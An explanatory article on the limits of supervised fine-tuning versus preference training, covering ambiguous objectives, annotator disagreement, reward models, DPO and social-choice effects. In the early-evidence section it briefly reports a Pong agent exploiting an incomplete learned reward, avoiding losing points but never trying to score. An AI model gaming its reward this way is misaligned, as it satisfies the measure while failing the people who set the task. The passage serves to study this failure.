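# When supervised fine-tuning is not enough: ambiguous objectives, hard-to-define metrics and multi-step coherence

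## What demonstrations teach and what comparisons teach

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is one of the standard steps in turning a general language model into an assistant. Developers collect example responses, called demonstrations, written by people or other models, and train the model to make it more likely to produce similar text. Many developers then add preference training, in which the model learns from judgements that one response to a prompt is better than another. The usual justification is that demonstrations cannot convey qualities such as empathy, humour or coherence over a long exchange.

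That justification relies on three notions. An ambiguous objective is a task with many acceptable responses, or one on which judges disagree. A hard-to-define metric is a quality that people recognise but cannot state as a rule. Multi-step coherence is consistency and progress across a long text or many turns of conversation. Whether any of them shows that SFT falls short depends on what each kind of data teaches a model, which the training objectives specify fairly precisely.

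### Imitating an example

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably give answers and may continue a question with more questions.

SFT keeps the prediction task and changes the text. Each row of data pairs a prompt x with a response y, and the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the response's tokens:

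loss(x, y) = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here π stands for the model's probabilities and yₜ for the t-th token of the example. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, while one at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore adjusts the model most on the tokens it found least likely, whether or not they made the response good. The earlier tokens in the formula always come from the example, not from the model's own output. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, compare this with behaviour cloning, which copies an expert's actions without a reward signal, and note that in both, errors can compound once the learner strays from the expert's path.

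Suppose a user writes "My dog died yesterday". The same prompt could appear in either kind of data set.

| | Demonstration row | Preference row |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | My dog died yesterday. | My dog died yesterday. |
| Response | "I'm so sorry. What was your dog's name?" | A: "I'm so sorry. What was your dog's name?" B: "I'm sorry for your loss. Here are five ways to cope with grief…" |
| Label | None: the response is itself the target | A is better than B |
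| Information in the row | One complete response worth producing | Which of two responses deserves more probability |
| Missing from the row | Which features matter, and how other responses compare | Why A won, by how much, and whether A is good at all |

The demonstration supplies a whole response, even one the model would hardly ever have written unaided. But the row does not separate the condolence from the question, or show whether the brevity was deliberate. "Oh no, I'm sorry, that's awful" might serve just as well, yet in this row it has the same status as the five-point list, because neither is the target. In practice, other data fills much of this gap. A model that saw thousands of condolences in pretraining will not generalise from the row at random, and many demonstrations in the same tone narrow the possibilities further.

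The preference row adds B, a plausible mistake with a negative label. Such labels are valuable for a reason Goldberg (2023) takes from learning theory in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. He argues that a teacher who only shows correct examples can mislead a learner by withholding the important ones, while a learner who can propose answers and hear that they are wrong is much harder to mislead. A stored pair provides only part of this advantage, because its negative feedback is on a mistake that somebody else selected and the learner cannot ask about its own.

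A's win also doesn't establish that A is a good answer. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on learning from human feedback, that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. The label also doesn't show why A was chosen. A is shorter than B, asks a question and contains no list, and any of these could explain the choice. Another judge, recently bereaved and wanting practical help, might have picked B.

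### From comparisons to a trained model

To train on such labels, developers need a link between judgements and probabilities. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the gap between two rewards fixes the odds of the judgement:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

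The logistic function σ turns any gap in reward into a number between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give an even chance, a gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. If every response to a prompt gained ten points of reward, no probability would change. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the field for statisticians, that comparisons identify only differences in reward. They cannot set a level above which a response counts as good.

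A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers often build one from a pretrained language model by replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train it to maximise the probability of the recorded judgements under the Bradley-Terry formula. The trained model can score responses that no person has seen, which makes the next step practical.

That step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of whatever scored well, subject to a penalty:

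maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The starting model π₀ is usually the product of SFT. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for the sort of text it was trained on, so its scores become unreliable if the new model moves too far from π₀. The penalty also preserves variety, since maximizing reward alone could lead the model to produce a single high-scoring answer.

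This objective has an exact solution:

π⋆(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best model multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then divides by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities for the prompt add up to one. Suppose the starting model wrote the five-point list three times as often as the short condolence, and the condolence has a reward one point higher. With β at 0.5, the condolence's probability relative to the list is multiplied by e², about 7.4, which makes it roughly two and a half times as likely as the list. With β at 5, the factor is only about 1.2, so the list remains more likely.

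The formula multiplies each response's starting probability, so a response that starts with almost none will keep almost none unless its reward is enormous. Comparisons therefore mostly select among things the model can already write. In their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also conclude that preference methods usually reshape behaviour already within the model's reach, while demonstrations can also bring in behaviour it would not reliably produce. They allow for exceptions, such as when the preferred responses come from a much stronger model. This limit on comparisons is a good reason to run SFT first, and it means that a preference stage normally depends on the SFT stage it is meant to improve on.

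Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov's team solved the formula above for the reward, which comes out as β times the log of the ratio between new and starting probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so that extra term cancels, and the language model can stand in for the reward model:

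loss(x, A, B) = − log σ( β log [π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β log [π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)] )

The DPO loss falls as A becomes more likely relative to B than it was under the starting model. Each update makes A more likely and B less likely, with larger steps for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. DPO needs no text generation during training, so it takes much less compute than reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues observe that it still assumes a single hidden score for each response underlies the judgements. That assumption is less plausible wherever judges disagree.

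### The label and the source of the samples

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the best-known recipe for using comparisons, which OpenAI followed to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained earlier versions on demonstrations alone. It then collected human comparisons between outputs of its own models and used these preferences as a reward signal. This changed the label from a response to imitate into a judgement, and the training text from other people's writing to the model's own.

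Zhao and colleagues separate the question of where the text comes from from the question of what form its supervision takes. Each question has two possible answers, so the main methods fall into four groups.

| | Fixed data | The model's own fresh outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Demonstrations** | SFT | Imitation with an interactive expert |
| **Judgements** | Offline DPO | Online reinforcement learning |

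Imitation with an interactive expert is probably the least familiar of these. The model writes, and a person or stronger model supplies what should have come next at the points the model reached. Those corrections become new demonstrations, without anyone comparing two responses. DAgger, an older imitation learning algorithm, works this way. If the model had begun its reply about the dog with "Here are five ways", the expert would show how to recover from that opening.

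The line between offline DPO and on-policy training, which uses the model's own current outputs, is less sharp than it appears in the table. In the original DPO procedure, the starting model generates the pairs, so they are close to the model's own outputs at first and become less so as training changes the model. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" loosely, for text from an earlier checkpoint or a closely related model.

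The two axes of this table need separate arguments. If people can judge condolences better than they can write them, that is a reason to train on judgements, but a fixed file of judgements might be enough. Training on the model's own outputs makes sense if the model goes wrong because it never practises on its own earlier sentences, though the feedback might only need to be an expert's corrections.

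Some experiments vary the two choices separately. To shorten models' reasoning, *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) kept the SFT loss and changed only the source of the text. Continually resampling from the current model shortened the reasoning quickly and preserved accuracy. A variant that worked through fixed data sets shortened it modestly and lost a good deal of performance. So the source of the text can matter a great deal even without preference labels, at least in reasoning tasks, where accuracy is easy to check.

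*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, ran DPO on EuroLLM-9B, first with pairs from the model's own outputs and then with pairs from a different model. With the model's own outputs, DPO won in 10 of 14 settings. With the other model's outputs, its gains over the baseline never exceeded 1.7 points and were often flat or slightly negative. But DPO still beat SFT when both used the other model's outputs, which suggests that the comparison itself helped.

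External preference pairs sometimes train a model better than pairs made from its own outputs. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) put three models through two rounds of DPO with every ordering of own and external pairs. Llama-3 did better with its own outputs throughout, and Phi-2 did better with external ones. Zephyr did better with its own only after a round on external pairs. The paper's explanation is that a model first needs to acquire the preferred behaviour from external data and can later refine it on its own outputs. This fits the multiplication in the optimum formula, although three models are weak evidence for a general theory of stages.

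### The usual case against SFT alone

Liu and colleagues make the standard claim that SFT alone "has important limitations". Good demonstrations are expensive to collect at scale. A model trained on a fixed set of demonstrations does not adapt to new preferences without retraining. Properties such as politeness, tone or creativity are hard to specify as one correct response, and people often find it much easier to compare two candidates than to write an ideal one.

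These reasons do not all support the same remedy. The one about cost concerns the label and relies on the generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good response and recognising one. The objection to static data applies equally to a fixed set of comparisons or a reward model trained on last year's judgements, and fresh demonstrations would answer it as well as fresh comparisons would. The argument about tone and creativity matters most for qualities such as empathy, but it assumes that SFT needs a single correct response. None of the reasons concerns errors that build up over a long conversation, which belong to the other axis.

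Another argument against SFT concerns facts. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made it in a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, and Goldberg expanded on it. A training row might ask for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and give the answer "Solo". If the model learned that fact in pretraining, the row teaches it to answer from what it knows. If not, the row teaches it to answer confidently without any basis, and whoever wrote the row cannot tell which case applies. Goldberg concludes that truthful answering requires reinforcement learning, since invented answers will score badly in the long run. The claim that training on unfamiliar facts encourages invented answers has held up fairly well. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly and that false answers increase linearly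 as they learn them. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on known facts held out of training fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown ones, but stayed stable when the researchers left the unknown ones out. The second result weakens Goldberg's conclusion, because it suggests that the problem is the choice of facts rather than imitation. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) accordingly stays within SFT, classifying each claim in a training response as known or unknown to the base model and altering the targets to match. Goldberg also limits his argument to questions that seek information and leaves creative requests aside. It does not address failures of taste, such as answering "My dog died yesterday" with a list of coping strategies, which do not come from missing knowledge.

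## Ambiguous objectives: many acceptable answers and judges who disagree

The argument that SFT is poorly suited to tone and creativity assumes that training needs one correct response, which many requests don't have. But people call a request ambiguous for at least three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

An open request has many good answers, and several would satisfy the user. In response to "Write a metaphor about time", for example, a model could describe time as a river or a weaver. An underspecified request leaves out something the user has in mind. When one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program), one response described itself as a server, and another printed the command prompt that a real server would show. Both readings are sensible, but the user probably wanted only one. Divided taste comes from the judges rather than the request.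 When someone asked for a refried bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, both responses were nonsense verse about cooking beans, and judges disagreed about which was better.

The database and recipe examples come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which examined two data sets where several people had judged each pair of responses. Judges clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then assigned causes to a sample of the disagreements by hand. About a fifth involved an underspecified prompt. Aesthetic taste played a part in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 22% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and preferences about the amount of detail in 38% and 44%. These shares are rough, because one disagreement could have several causes and the researchers agreed only moderately with each other about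 them. Still, errors in the responses played a part in at most a quarter of cases, so the disagreements are hard to dismiss as noise.

Open requests are also common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) filtered real chatbot queries, keeping only short ones in English, and used a language model to sort them. They found 26,070 that allowed many valid answers and 8,817 that did not. This ratio of about three to one is an estimate that depends on the model's sorting and covers only short English queries.

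### The argument from diversity

The argument that open requests defeat SFT has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many different responses to the request are acceptable.
2. The training data contains one of them, or a few.
3. The loss penalises the model for giving probability to the others.
4. So the model learns the wrong thing.

Goldberg describes a version of this argument in which training punishes even slight departures from the prescribed text. He adds that the prescribed wording may be hard for the model to learn when it could already produce an equally good alternative. He calls the argument very intuitive but not very convincing, because supervised learning seems to work well in practice and reinforcement learning is difficult. He had long doubted that the problem was important enough, and in 2023 he wrote that he was still not convinced.

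The first two premises are sound for open requests. Jiang and Chai's team note that data sets for this kind of training rarely contain several distinct responses to one prompt. The third premise is true only in a limited sense. Probabilities add up to one, so any probability the model assigns to other responses is unavailable for the example. But the loss does not mark those responses as bad, and training on one gentle condolence may well make others more likely too.

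When writers give different acceptable answers to the same prompt, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to give each answer as often as the writers did, rather than to blend them. Take the prompt "Please suggest a drink", which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Suppose half the writers suggest coffee and half suggest tea. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives "coffee" and "tea" half the probability each after the words "I would suggest". Once the model has sampled "coffee", it continues with a sentence about coffee. A model trained to predict a number by minimising squared error would instead learn the average, so if it were shown 10 and 20 equally often, it would answer 15.

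This reply assumes plenty of data, a flexible enough model and sampling from the learned probabilities unchanged. With one response per prompt, the model has to infer the range of acceptable answers from similar prompts, and many passes over a small data set can push it towards the exact wording it saw. If developers always select the most likely next token, users will get the majority answer every time, even if the model has learned the proportions perfectly. But the first problem is a shortage of data, which more demonstrations per prompt would help with, and the second comes from how developers generate text. Neither requires preference labels to fix. Addressing Goldberg's point about awkward wording doesn't require them either, because an editor could correct the model's own drafts.

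### Sixty per cent of writers, seventy per cent of readers

One remaining objection is that SFT copies how often writers wrote something, which may differ from how much readers value it. For example, writers might give advice because their instructions asked for thoroughness, or because a list is easy to produce.

Suppose 60% of writers answer "My dog died yesterday" with a condolence and 40% with advice. If p is the model's probability of a condolence, the average loss for this choice is

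−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest where 0.6/p equals 0.4/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6. Raising p to 0.9 would increase it from 0.67 to 0.98. SFT therefore reproduces the writers' 60/40 split.

If 70% of readers prefer the condolence, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The preference optimum multiplies the starting odds, 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, by exp(0.85/β). With β at 0.5, that factor is about 5.4, so the odds become 8.2 to 1 and the condolence's share is 8.2/9.2, or 89%. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 4,800 and the share is 99.99%.

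| | Odds of condolence to advice | Share of condolences | Replies of the kind the reader prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 54% |
| Preference optimum, β = 1 | 3.5 to 1 | 78% | 61% |
| Preference optimum, β = 0.5 | 8.2 to 1 | 89% | 66% |
| Preference optimum, β = 0.1 | about 7,200 to 1 | 99.99% | 70% |

The last column assumes that readers arrive at random, so it adds 70% of the condolence share to 30% of the advice share. By this measure, preference training does what its advocates claim and moves the model from what writers tended to produce towards what readers tend to like. It can also nearly eliminate the replies that a minority prefers. Three readers in ten would rather have advice, but the model gives it in 11% of its replies at β = 0.5 and in about one in 7,000 at β = 0.1. Only the developer's choice of β differs between the two cases.

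Xiao and colleagues show that the optimum matches the readers' 70/30 split only if β is 1 and the starting model favours neither response. Otherwise the split is distorted, even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, minority preferences practically vanish. Their remedy replaces the penalty for moving away from the starting model with a term that rewards spreading probability across responses, and its optimum in this example would be exactly 70/30. The pure form of the method made one small model, OPT-1.3B, produce very unnatural text, so they limited the new term to responses that were already reasonably likely. By their own measure, the revised method reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model by 41% on OPT-1.3B and 29% on Llama-2-7B.

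But matching the population with a 70/30 split would give readers the kind of reply they prefer 58% of the time, compared with 66% at β = 0.5. It protects the minority taste by sending advice to more people who do not want it. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to receive the wrong reply, which the comparisons do not measure.

### One reward for many judges

In the grief example, a reward gap of 0.85 accurately reflects a 70/30 split, but it does not show who was in the minority or how much they cared. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgement but that the reward model does not receive as input. Examples include the judge's identity, circumstances only the judge could observe, the criterion the judge was applying, and the judge's own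 inconsistency.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. They therefore prefer responses that leave the grant out, and training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that mentioning the grant makes a response 1 point less useful to 80% of students and 20 points more useful to the other 20%. The average student gains 3.2 points, yet responses that mention the grant lose 80% of their comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also warn against the opposite error of serving whoever has the most extreme preferences,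 which could be dangerous.

With three or more candidate responses, the way training combines the judgements also matters. The same researchers prove that fitting the Bradley-Terry model to pooled judgements ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average chance of being preferred to another candidate. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can score every response independently.

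Suppose there are three replies to the grief message: a brief condolence, a condolence with one suggestion, and a five-point list. Fifty-five percent of readers rank them in that order. The other 45% put the condolence with a suggestion first, the list second and the brief condolence last.

| | Brief condolence | Condolence with a suggestion | Five-point list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the brief condolence | – | 45% | 45% |
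| Wins against the condolence with a suggestion | 55% | – | 0% |
| Wins against the list | 55% | 100% | – |
| Average (Borda count) | 55% | 72.5% | 22.5% |

The condolence with a suggestion gets the highest reward, although most readers prefer the brief one to it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies voting theory to preference training, explains that the Borda count favours broad acceptability over strong support. The classic criticism is that bland options can beat distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike, which is a serious drawback for tone and creative work.

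The winner also depends on which responses are compared and how the judgements are processed, even if readers' preferences stay the same. Without the list, which nobody ranks first, the brief condolence would win with 55%. Many developers reduce the judgements on each pair to a majority vote before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this turns the rule into the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head majorities each response wins. The brief condolence would come first under that rule because it wins both of its contests.

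Real reward models reflect disagreement among judges less well than the ideal one in these examples. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored the two responses about as far apart when judges disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every individual label. One public model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, gave its higher-scoring response an average 76% chance of winning on pairs that most judges had called a tie. The researchers also tested whether a small gap between the two scores indicated that judges disagreed. The standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on this test, where guessing would score 0.5.

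### Rewards for particular readers

In the grief example, no single mixture of condolences and advice can give more than 70% of readers the kind of reply they prefer. A model that knew which reader was writing could in principle give every reader the kind they prefer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) divides attempts to go beyond a single reward into those that replace the score with a distribution of scores and those that use information about the judges.

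Siththaranjan's team proposed a method of the first type, in which a model predicts an average reward and a spread for each response. A wide spread is a sign of hidden context. Zhang's team trained a variant that scored 0.62 at detecting divided judges on MultiPref, compared with 0.44 for a standard model trained on the same labels. The variant was about as accurate as the standard model at predicting which response people preferred. Such models help developers find contested examples and treat them separately, but they don't show which reader wants which response.

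Personalised reward models score the same answer differently for different judges. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a few reward components shared by everyone and a set of weights for each judge. For example, if the components are comfort and practical help, a condolence might score 2 and 0 on them, and a list of advice 0.5 and 2. For a judge with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the condolence is worth 1.8 and the list 0.65. For a judge with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the condolence is worth 0.6 and the list 1.55. Because the components are shared, the method may need only a handful of comparisons to learn a new judge's weights.

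The approach works only if a few components cover most of what people want, and there is some evidence that they do. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, used GPT-4o to infer the reasons behind 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. They found that 21 categories covered over 89% of the distinct reasons. Some categories conflict, such as thoroughness, which appeared in 39% of choices, and concision, which appeared in 15%. The reasons were GPT-4o's guesses, although participants in a 50-person check selected the guessed reason more than 70% of the time. The study counted reasons across choices and did not follow individuals, so it does not establish that each person has stable weights.

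Personalisation also needs data that developers often lack. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues that the users in the data must differ enough to reveal the components that matter. If nobody in the training data wanted practical help, more comparisons from the same people would not reveal that component. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that even finding the best single model for a mixed population may require knowing who made each judgement, which data sets often do not record. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) seeks to serve individual users without this information, which it says several existing methods need. Even if personalisation succeeds, Halpern and colleagues warn that a model fitted closely to each user could narrow the information they see and reinforce what they already believe.

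### Resolving ambiguity or settling it by vote

Preference labels affect the three kinds of ambiguity differently. With an open request, there may be nothing to resolve. If a river and a weaver are equally good metaphors, the right label is a tie, and forcing a choice adds a distinction that no user asked for. Optimisation can then amplify that distinction, which is one way preference training can reduce variety. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can reduce variety if they ultimately select one target from several acceptable alternatives.

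When a request is underspecified, judges label responses based on their guesses about what the user meant. Combining many guesses identifies the most common reading, which is a sensible default, but a clarifying question could reveal what this particular user wanted. Zhang and colleagues found that model judges, language models that score responses in place of people, tend to give such questions lower scores. Responses that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for responses that asked for clarification. On a benchmark called WildBench, the clarifying response lost in five of six underspecified cases. Six cases is a very small sample, and covering several readings is sometimes more useful than asking. Even so, training on such scores would discourage clarifying questions, the only replies that could settle what the user meant.

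When judges' tastes differ, training on a single reward chooses between them by something close to a vote, using the Borda count or another rule. That may be reasonable for a default tone, since the model has to use some tone. But losing the vote does not make a taste mistaken, and a model trained on the result will treat a narrow majority and a near-consensus as different only in degree.

### When the user names a style or an audience

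Some ambiguity disappears if the user adds a few words. In another request from Zhang's sample, someone who had overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" wanted an explanation, and judges disagreed about how technical it should be. If the user had written "explain it to a ten-year-old" or "explain it to a physics student", the judges would probably have disagreed much less.

SFT can handle this kind of request well. When the prompt states the audience, the model learns a separate distribution of responses for each audience instead of one mixture for everybody. In the grief example, writers might split 60/40 on the bare message but 95/5 in favour of advice if it ended "What should I do now?". Copying the writers' proportions then causes little harm, because nearly all of them wrote what the user wanted. The training data must contain such instructions, with demonstrations that follow them. The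 model then receives context that the writers would otherwise have had to guess, and no one has to compare two responses.

Adding words to the prompt also helps after preference training. A response that the model rarely gives by default may still be likely when the user asks for it, because the probability of a response depends on the prompt. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that prompting alone reliably increased the measured diversity of models' responses, though users still have to work out what to ask for.

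The "Jabberwocky" recipe shows the limit of this remedy. The user named the subject and the style, and the judges still disagreed about the verse. A longer prompt might describe a particular reader's taste, or the model might learn it from that reader's past choices. But some of what makes one nonsense poem better than another is hard to put into any instruction. For example, a user can clearly ask for "a funny one" without telling the model how to make it funny.

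## Hard-to-define metrics: qualities people can judge but not specify

Funniness is a hard-to-define metric. People can tell whether a joke is funny, but nobody has a formula for how funny it is.

A metric can be hard to define even when it is easy to judge and judges agree. Anyone can see within a couple of seconds whether a simulated robot has done a backflip, but it is hard to write that judgement as a formula over the robot's position and speed. Other metrics are difficult for different reasons. Whether troubleshooting advice fixed a printer is well defined, but someone has to go and look at the printer to find out. The merit of the "Jabberwocky" recipe is difficult to measure because judges disagree about it.

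Qualities of text are usually less clear-cut. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts and hired people to compare the summaries. They gave these labellers six criteria, including accuracy, clarity and concision, in rough order of importance, but told them that "there aren't hard and fast rules" for trading one off against another and that they would learn this through practice. The researchers could name the criteria but not specify their weights. Labellers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other on 65% to 80%, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of the cases they had discussed. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have come from the difficulty of judging rather than from fixed differences in taste, although people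 may also agree after a discussion because one has persuaded the other.

ROUGE, a common formula for summary quality, measures the overlap between a summary and a reference written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues found that it matched the labellers' choice about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by SFT, but did no better than chance on summaries from their better models.

### What the SFT loss measures

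SFT needs no formula for quality because it compares the model's probabilities with examples. But its loss applies the same rule to every token, and quality often depends on a few tokens.

A 40-token joke may depend on its last word to be funny. If one model gives that word a probability of 0.5 after the set-up and another gives it 0.05, the second model's loss on that token is higher by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). Averaged over the joke, the difference is 2.3/40, or 0.058 nats per token. Two much less serious changes would raise the loss by the same amount.

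| Change to the model | Rise in average loss per token | Chance of the decisive word after the set-up |
|---|---|---|
| The last word falls from 0.5 to 0.05 | 0.058 | 5% |
| An adverb in the set-up falls from 0.5 to 0.05 | 0.058 | 50% |
| Every token becomes 5.6% less likely | 0.058 | 47% |

The first model ruins the joke 19 times out of 20. The other two tell it about as well as before, perhaps with slightly different wording. A developer who looked only at the loss could not distinguish the three models.

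Training strongly raises the probability of the unlikely punchline, but it raises the adverb's probability just as strongly. Developers could give the decisive word extra weight, but they would need a rule for finding decisive words, and hard-to-define metrics lack such rules. Stiennon and colleagues similarly object that, when a model is trained on summaries, the loss does not distinguish an invented fact from an unimportant choice between synonyms. They add that it rewards the model for imitating poor demonstrations as well as good ones.

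They also tested how well likelihood tracks quality, using pairs of summaries written by models trained on human feedback. Labellers preferred the summary to which an SFT model gave the higher probability at most 50% of the time, and larger SFT models did not reliably do better. A reward model predicted the labellers' choice 62% of the time. This suggests that once summaries are fairly good, higher likelihood is a poor guide to which is better. It does not prove that SFT models write badly, because ranking good summaries is a different task from writing one.

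### The argument from judging

Advocates of preference training make a more ambitious argument than this complaint about the loss:

1. People recognise quality that they cannot write down as a rule.
2. They also recognise quality that they cannot produce.
3. A model can learn to judge more easily than it can learn to write.
4. Therefore, a model trained against a learned judge can surpass the people who wrote the demonstrations.

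The first premise is plausible, but it counts only against formulas, and SFT learns from demonstrations. A comedian can write a funny joke without defining "funny", and SFT can train a model on that joke without a definition. If developers can't specify a quality, they need people to supply the standard, and people can do that by writing examples as well as by judging outputs.

The case against SFT therefore depends heavily on the second premise, which is clearly true of some robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's.

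Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, generalises the point to language models and writes that imitation "cannot reach anything you can only judge". In the book's example, a model learned to use a search engine from thousands of expert traces, in which people who found thin results searched again before answering. Given a real question, the model searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Verma argues that the decision to search again depends on the question, the results and what the model already knows, so no collection of examples can cover every case.

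But the experts in those traces did demonstrate the second search, so the model failed to generalise from demonstrations rather than lacking them. Verma's book is also about tasks where a program can check the answer, not about taste, and it recommends SFT for teaching a format, a tone or a fixed procedure. The quoted claim is not strictly true either, because people who can judge responses can pick the best of many samples from a model and use them as demonstrations for SFT. Their judgement then determines the choice of data, and the loss stays the same.

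For most writing, the second premise holds only in a weaker form. Many people can write a decent condolence note, and some can write a good joke, but they may not do it reliably or quickly. Judging is often faster. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare two short video clips. That speed is a reason to collect comparisons even when people can write good demonstrations.

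### Examples without mistakes

Even when skilled people write them, demonstrations show only what to do and contain no labelled failures, which a learner may need. Goldberg's argument about negative feedback, introduced in the first section, applies especially to qualities no one has defined, because the learner has to infer the standard from examples.

Suppose every joke in a data set ends with a pun. The examples fit the rule "end with a surprise", but they also fit "end with a pun". A model that learned the second rule would reproduce the training jokes as well as one that learned the first, but it would write laboured puns for new prompts. A single laboured pun with a low rating would separate the two rules, whereas more good jokes of the same kind would not.

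The theoretical result behind the argument assumes that the teacher's verdicts are truthful. Goldberg believes that negative feedback is part of the reason to use reinforcement learning, but notes that the argument relies on a hypothesis about careless demonstrators that may not hold. In the pun example, a more varied set of jokes would also separate the rules, and pretraining has already exposed the model to many jokes that do not end in puns.

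### Early evidence: backflips, style and summaries

The first experiments with this approach in modern deep learning compared human judgement with formulas. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked them to choose the better one. A network learned from these choices to predict a reward for each moment, with the Bradley-Terry model applied to the total reward in each clip. Reinforcement learning trained the agent on that reward while people continued to compare new clips.

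On eight standard robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons gave results close to training with the tasks' true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The researchers then tried behaviours that had no ready-made reward. A simulated robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. They offered videos as evidence, which is a weaker test than in their other experiments, but there are few other ways to evaluate a behaviour that no formula defines.

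The team chose comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to give consistent absolute scores. The timing of the comparisons also mattered. If the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start of training, it captured only part of the true reward, and the agent exploited what it missed. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on endlessly. More comparisons of early behaviour would not necessarily fix this, because the problem is which stage of training the samples come from.

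A later experiment showed that a judge also needs to see enough of a behavior to evaluate it. *Preference Transformer* (2023) used 300 comparisons to teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do two backflips in a single jump. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed because it could not count the rotations. Similarly, a punchline has to be judged together with its set-up, because it isn't funny without it.

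In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The model continued book excerpts by 24 tokens, and labellers chose the best of four continuations for being "positive and happy" or, in a separate task, "vividly descriptive". For each task, 5,000 such choices were enough to train a reward model. On the first task, labellers preferred the fine-tuned model to the original in 88% of cases, and to a model trained against a sentiment classifier in 77%. That classifier had been trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones.

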